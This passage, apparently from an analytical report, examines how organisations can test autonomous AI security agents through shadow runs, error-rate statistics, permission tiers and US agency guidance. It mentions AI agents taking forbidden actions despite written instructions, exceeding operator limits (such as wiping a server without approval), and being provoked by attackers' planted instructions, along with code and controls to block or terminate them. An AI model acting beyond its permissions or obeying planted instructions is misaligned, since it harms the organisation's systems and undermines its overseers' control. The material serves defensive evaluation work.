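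UnderDefense (2026) also reports a customer trial in which its agent agreed with the customer's own SOC team on 99.3% of 12,000 investigations over two weeks. If each side called 95% of the cases benign, chance agreement would be 90.5% and kappa would be 0.93, far better than if the agent had given the same answer every time. The agent and the team still disagreed on about 84 cases. At the same 95% rate, half of these would be cases that the agent dismissed but the team considered threats, so the agent would have dismissed 42 of the team's 600 threats, or 7%. UnderDefense doesn't say who was right in the cases where they disagreed.

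### What 300 error-free trials can prove

Before letting a defender act, an organisation also needs to count wrongful containments separately. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 4.9% for a rate of 1% and 300 trials. So even with no wrongful containments in 300 trials, the true rate could still be about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. A single error in the 300 trials would raise it to about 1.6%.

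If each trial is a proposed containment and the defender proposes 200 a day, a 1% rate of wrongful containment means two a day. UnderDefense puts the average volume at nearly 3,000 alerts a day. With 95% of them harmless, the same rate would cause about 28 wrongful containments a day if each harmless alert counts as a trial.

Smaller rates take much longer to establish:

| Upper limit on the rate | Error-free proposals needed | Time at 20 proposals a day |
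|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 15 days |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 5 months |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 4 years |

At 20 proposals a day, a perfect 60-day run would lower the limit to 0.25%, which still allows one wrongful containment every 20 days.

These calculations assume independent trials, and 50 identical alerts from one faulty software update are closer to one trial than to 50. Repeating a single test has a similar limitation. UnderDefense's *Deploying an AI SOC* (2026) recommends running each test case 5 to 15 times because an agent's answers vary. The repeated runs can reveal inconsistency, but passing all 15 still allows a failure rate of up to 18% on that case and doesn't test any others.

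Someone also has to decide whether each proposed containment would have been wrongful. An analyst who closed an alert after a quick look may have missed an attack that the defender noticed. A second reviewer should therefore investigate the disagreements and a sample of the agreements, since the analyst and the defender may have made the same mistake. Many alerts have no human decision to review. UnderDefense says 63% go unaddressed, yet a defender in service might act on any of them.

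### When analysts can see the proposal

Seeing an agent's conclusions changes analysts' decisions. In the phishing trial described earlier, Bono found that Microsoft's agent improved the accuracy of analysts' verdicts by 77%. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) compared analysts working on simulated cases with and without Dropzone AI's agent. Those with the agent were 45% to 61% faster and 22% to 29% more accurate. These results support giving analysts such tools, but they don't measure how well either agent would perform alone.

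Analysts in Bono's trial also repeated some of the agent's mistakes, which in a shadow run would make the defender look better than it is. Suppose analysts working alone would disagree with the defender on 15% of alerts. If they see its proposals and adopt them in half of those cases, agreement rises from 85% to 92.5% and passes the 90% test, although the defender hasn't improved. UnderDefense's scale is prone to this problem because humans review the AI's recommendations at the level where the test applies.

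To keep the defender's proposals from influencing analysts, the organisation can hide each proposal until an analyst has recorded a decision. It should then reveal any disagreement at once, in case the defender has noticed a real attack. Only the analyst's first decision should count towards agreement, because later decisions in the same incident may follow the proposal. Approval rates have the same weakness when a product asks a person to confirm each action, since someone who approves 98% of proposals may agree with them or may have stopped checking.

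### New attacks and rare emergencies

A shadow run covers only the attacks that occur during it. If an organisation has two severe incidents a year on average, at random times, the chance that none occurs is about 85% in a 30-day run and 72% in a 60-day run. In a run with no severe incidents, the agreement rate comes entirely from everyday alerts.

Historical replays and staged attacks can test the defender on emergencies that don't occur during the shadow run. UnderDefense, for example, says it simulates ransomware on new customers' networks to check that its detections work. The organisation should report these results separately from the shadow run's, because ten staged attacks would barely change an average over thousands of ordinary alerts, even if the defender failed on all ten.

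Attacks also change after the run ends. In *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, MeriTalk cites research by the security company Elastic, which found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. A defender that did well against slower attackers may not act in time against attackers this fast. The organisation changes too, so a defender tested in spring may not recognise the unusual but legitimate payments and logins at the end of the financial year.

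UnderDefense recommends reviewing a random 10% to 20% of the agent's verdicts every week. This should reveal frequent errors but will often miss isolated ones. If the agent wrongly dismissed five attacks in a week, a 10% sample would have a 41% chance of including any of them. Under the company's procedure, engineers use reviewers' disagreements with the agent to correct it on Wednesday, then retest it on the same sample on Friday. The agent could pass because of corrections that fit only those cases, so a fresh sample would be a better test.

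The company also claims that verdicts start to drift within eight weeks when teams skip this review. If so, the first results from a 60-day shadow run may be out of date by the time it ends.

### Permission by action class

An organisation can permit a defender one class of action at a time, beginning with actions that do little harm and are easy to reverse. Blackpoint started with accounts and is still validating automatic containment on computers. Box's *Big Security Bet #1* says the file-storage company's agent automatically follows set procedures for about 38% of events, mostly routine and lower-risk ones. Security MEA's *Sophos’ Agentic SOC Compresses Threat Response to 89 Seconds* reports the security company Sophos's claim that AI closes 52% of its customers' cases without human help. The 89-second figure covers only cases that Sophos authorises the AI to resolve, so comparing it with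 human times on the remaining cases would be misleading.

UnderDefense would let an agent revoke a single access token within seconds, but would send a proposal to reinstall a domain controller, a server that manages logins across a network, to a senior person. The following table extends that approach to other actions:

| Action | Harm if wrong | How to reverse it | Permission after a successful shadow run |
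|---|---|---|---|
| End a login session | The user has to sign in again | The user signs in | Act alone |
| Suspend an ordinary user's account | One person can't work | Enable the account | Act alone above a set confidence, and notify an analyst |
| Isolate a workstation | One machine loses its connection | Release it | Act alone, with automatic release after a set time |
| Isolate a server or suspend an administrator's account | A service may stop for everyone | Reconnect it and repair any damage | Ask a person first |
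| Wipe a machine | Loss of data and evidence | Restore what the backups contain | Always ask a person |

Each row needs its own evidence. A defender that proposes one server isolation a week would take almost six years to reach 300 proposals, so a shadow run can't justify full autonomy for that action in a reasonable time. The rarest actions are often the most disruptive, which is another reason to leave them to people.

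That caution delays the response. Florian Roth of Nextron Systems, quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), notes that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. An organisation can reduce the delay by naming in advance who may approve each action. It can also let the defender end suspicious sessions on a server while waiting for permission to isolate the server itself.

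UnderDefense warns that written instructions don't always stop a language model from taking forbidden actions. It recommends separate code that checks each risky action and can block it. The shadow run should include this code and record what it would have blocked. The tester should also deliberately send this code some forbidden commands, because the defender may not propose any during the run.

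UnderDefense's *AI SOC Best Practices Guide* adds conditions for moving from one stage to the next, including complete logs, a limit on how often people override the agent, and successful rollback of the agent's actions. An organisation can't test rollback in shadow mode because the agent hasn't taken any actions to undo. It has to practise rollback on test machines or on a few working machines whose users have agreed to take part.

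### What the US agencies ask for

On 30 November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), warning that attackers are using AI agents to break into more organisations, more quickly. According to CISA, the agents use the same techniques and weaknesses as before but try a greater variety of routes. CISA tells organisations to rehearse their response plans and to choose authorised users who can carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. Eddy's *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (2026) presents the alert as a call for speed, though CISA doesn't use the phrase "faster containment".

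CISA asks organisations to test containment actions, but it assigns those actions to people and doesn't mention autonomous defenders or shadow runs. An organisation could follow this advice by checking that its "isolate server" command works, without testing whether software chooses the right server.

In October 2026, CISA, the standards agency NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for "super intelligence", their term for advanced AI. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. The agencies recommend automatically enforcing a policy on how to respond when an agent exceeds its limits, and having ways to block, contain or terminate the agent quickly. They also recommend testing these controls before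 deploying them, with both people and AI systems trying to defeat them.

The October practices therefore include testing before automated containment, but this containment applies to the organisation's own AI agent, not an intruder. They don't require a shadow run or set an agreement threshold or maximum error rate. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the practices neglect organisations such as Hugging Face, which an AI agent attacked from outside.

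An autonomous defender would fit the agencies' definition of an agent. They use the term "control incident" for significant uninstructed actions that break the operator's limits. Wiping a server without the approval its operator required would probably count, but isolating the wrong laptop while acting within its permissions probably wouldn't. The agencies also treat actions caused by an attacker's planted instructions as instructed, so a wrongful containment provoked this way would not by itself be a control incident. Most errors that a shadow run measures therefore fall outside the definition.

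NIST may publish more relevant guidance later. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), its bulletin of 2 November, lists an update of the agency's general incident response guidelines as future work. Unlike the October practices, those guidelines are for any organisation that has to defend its own network.
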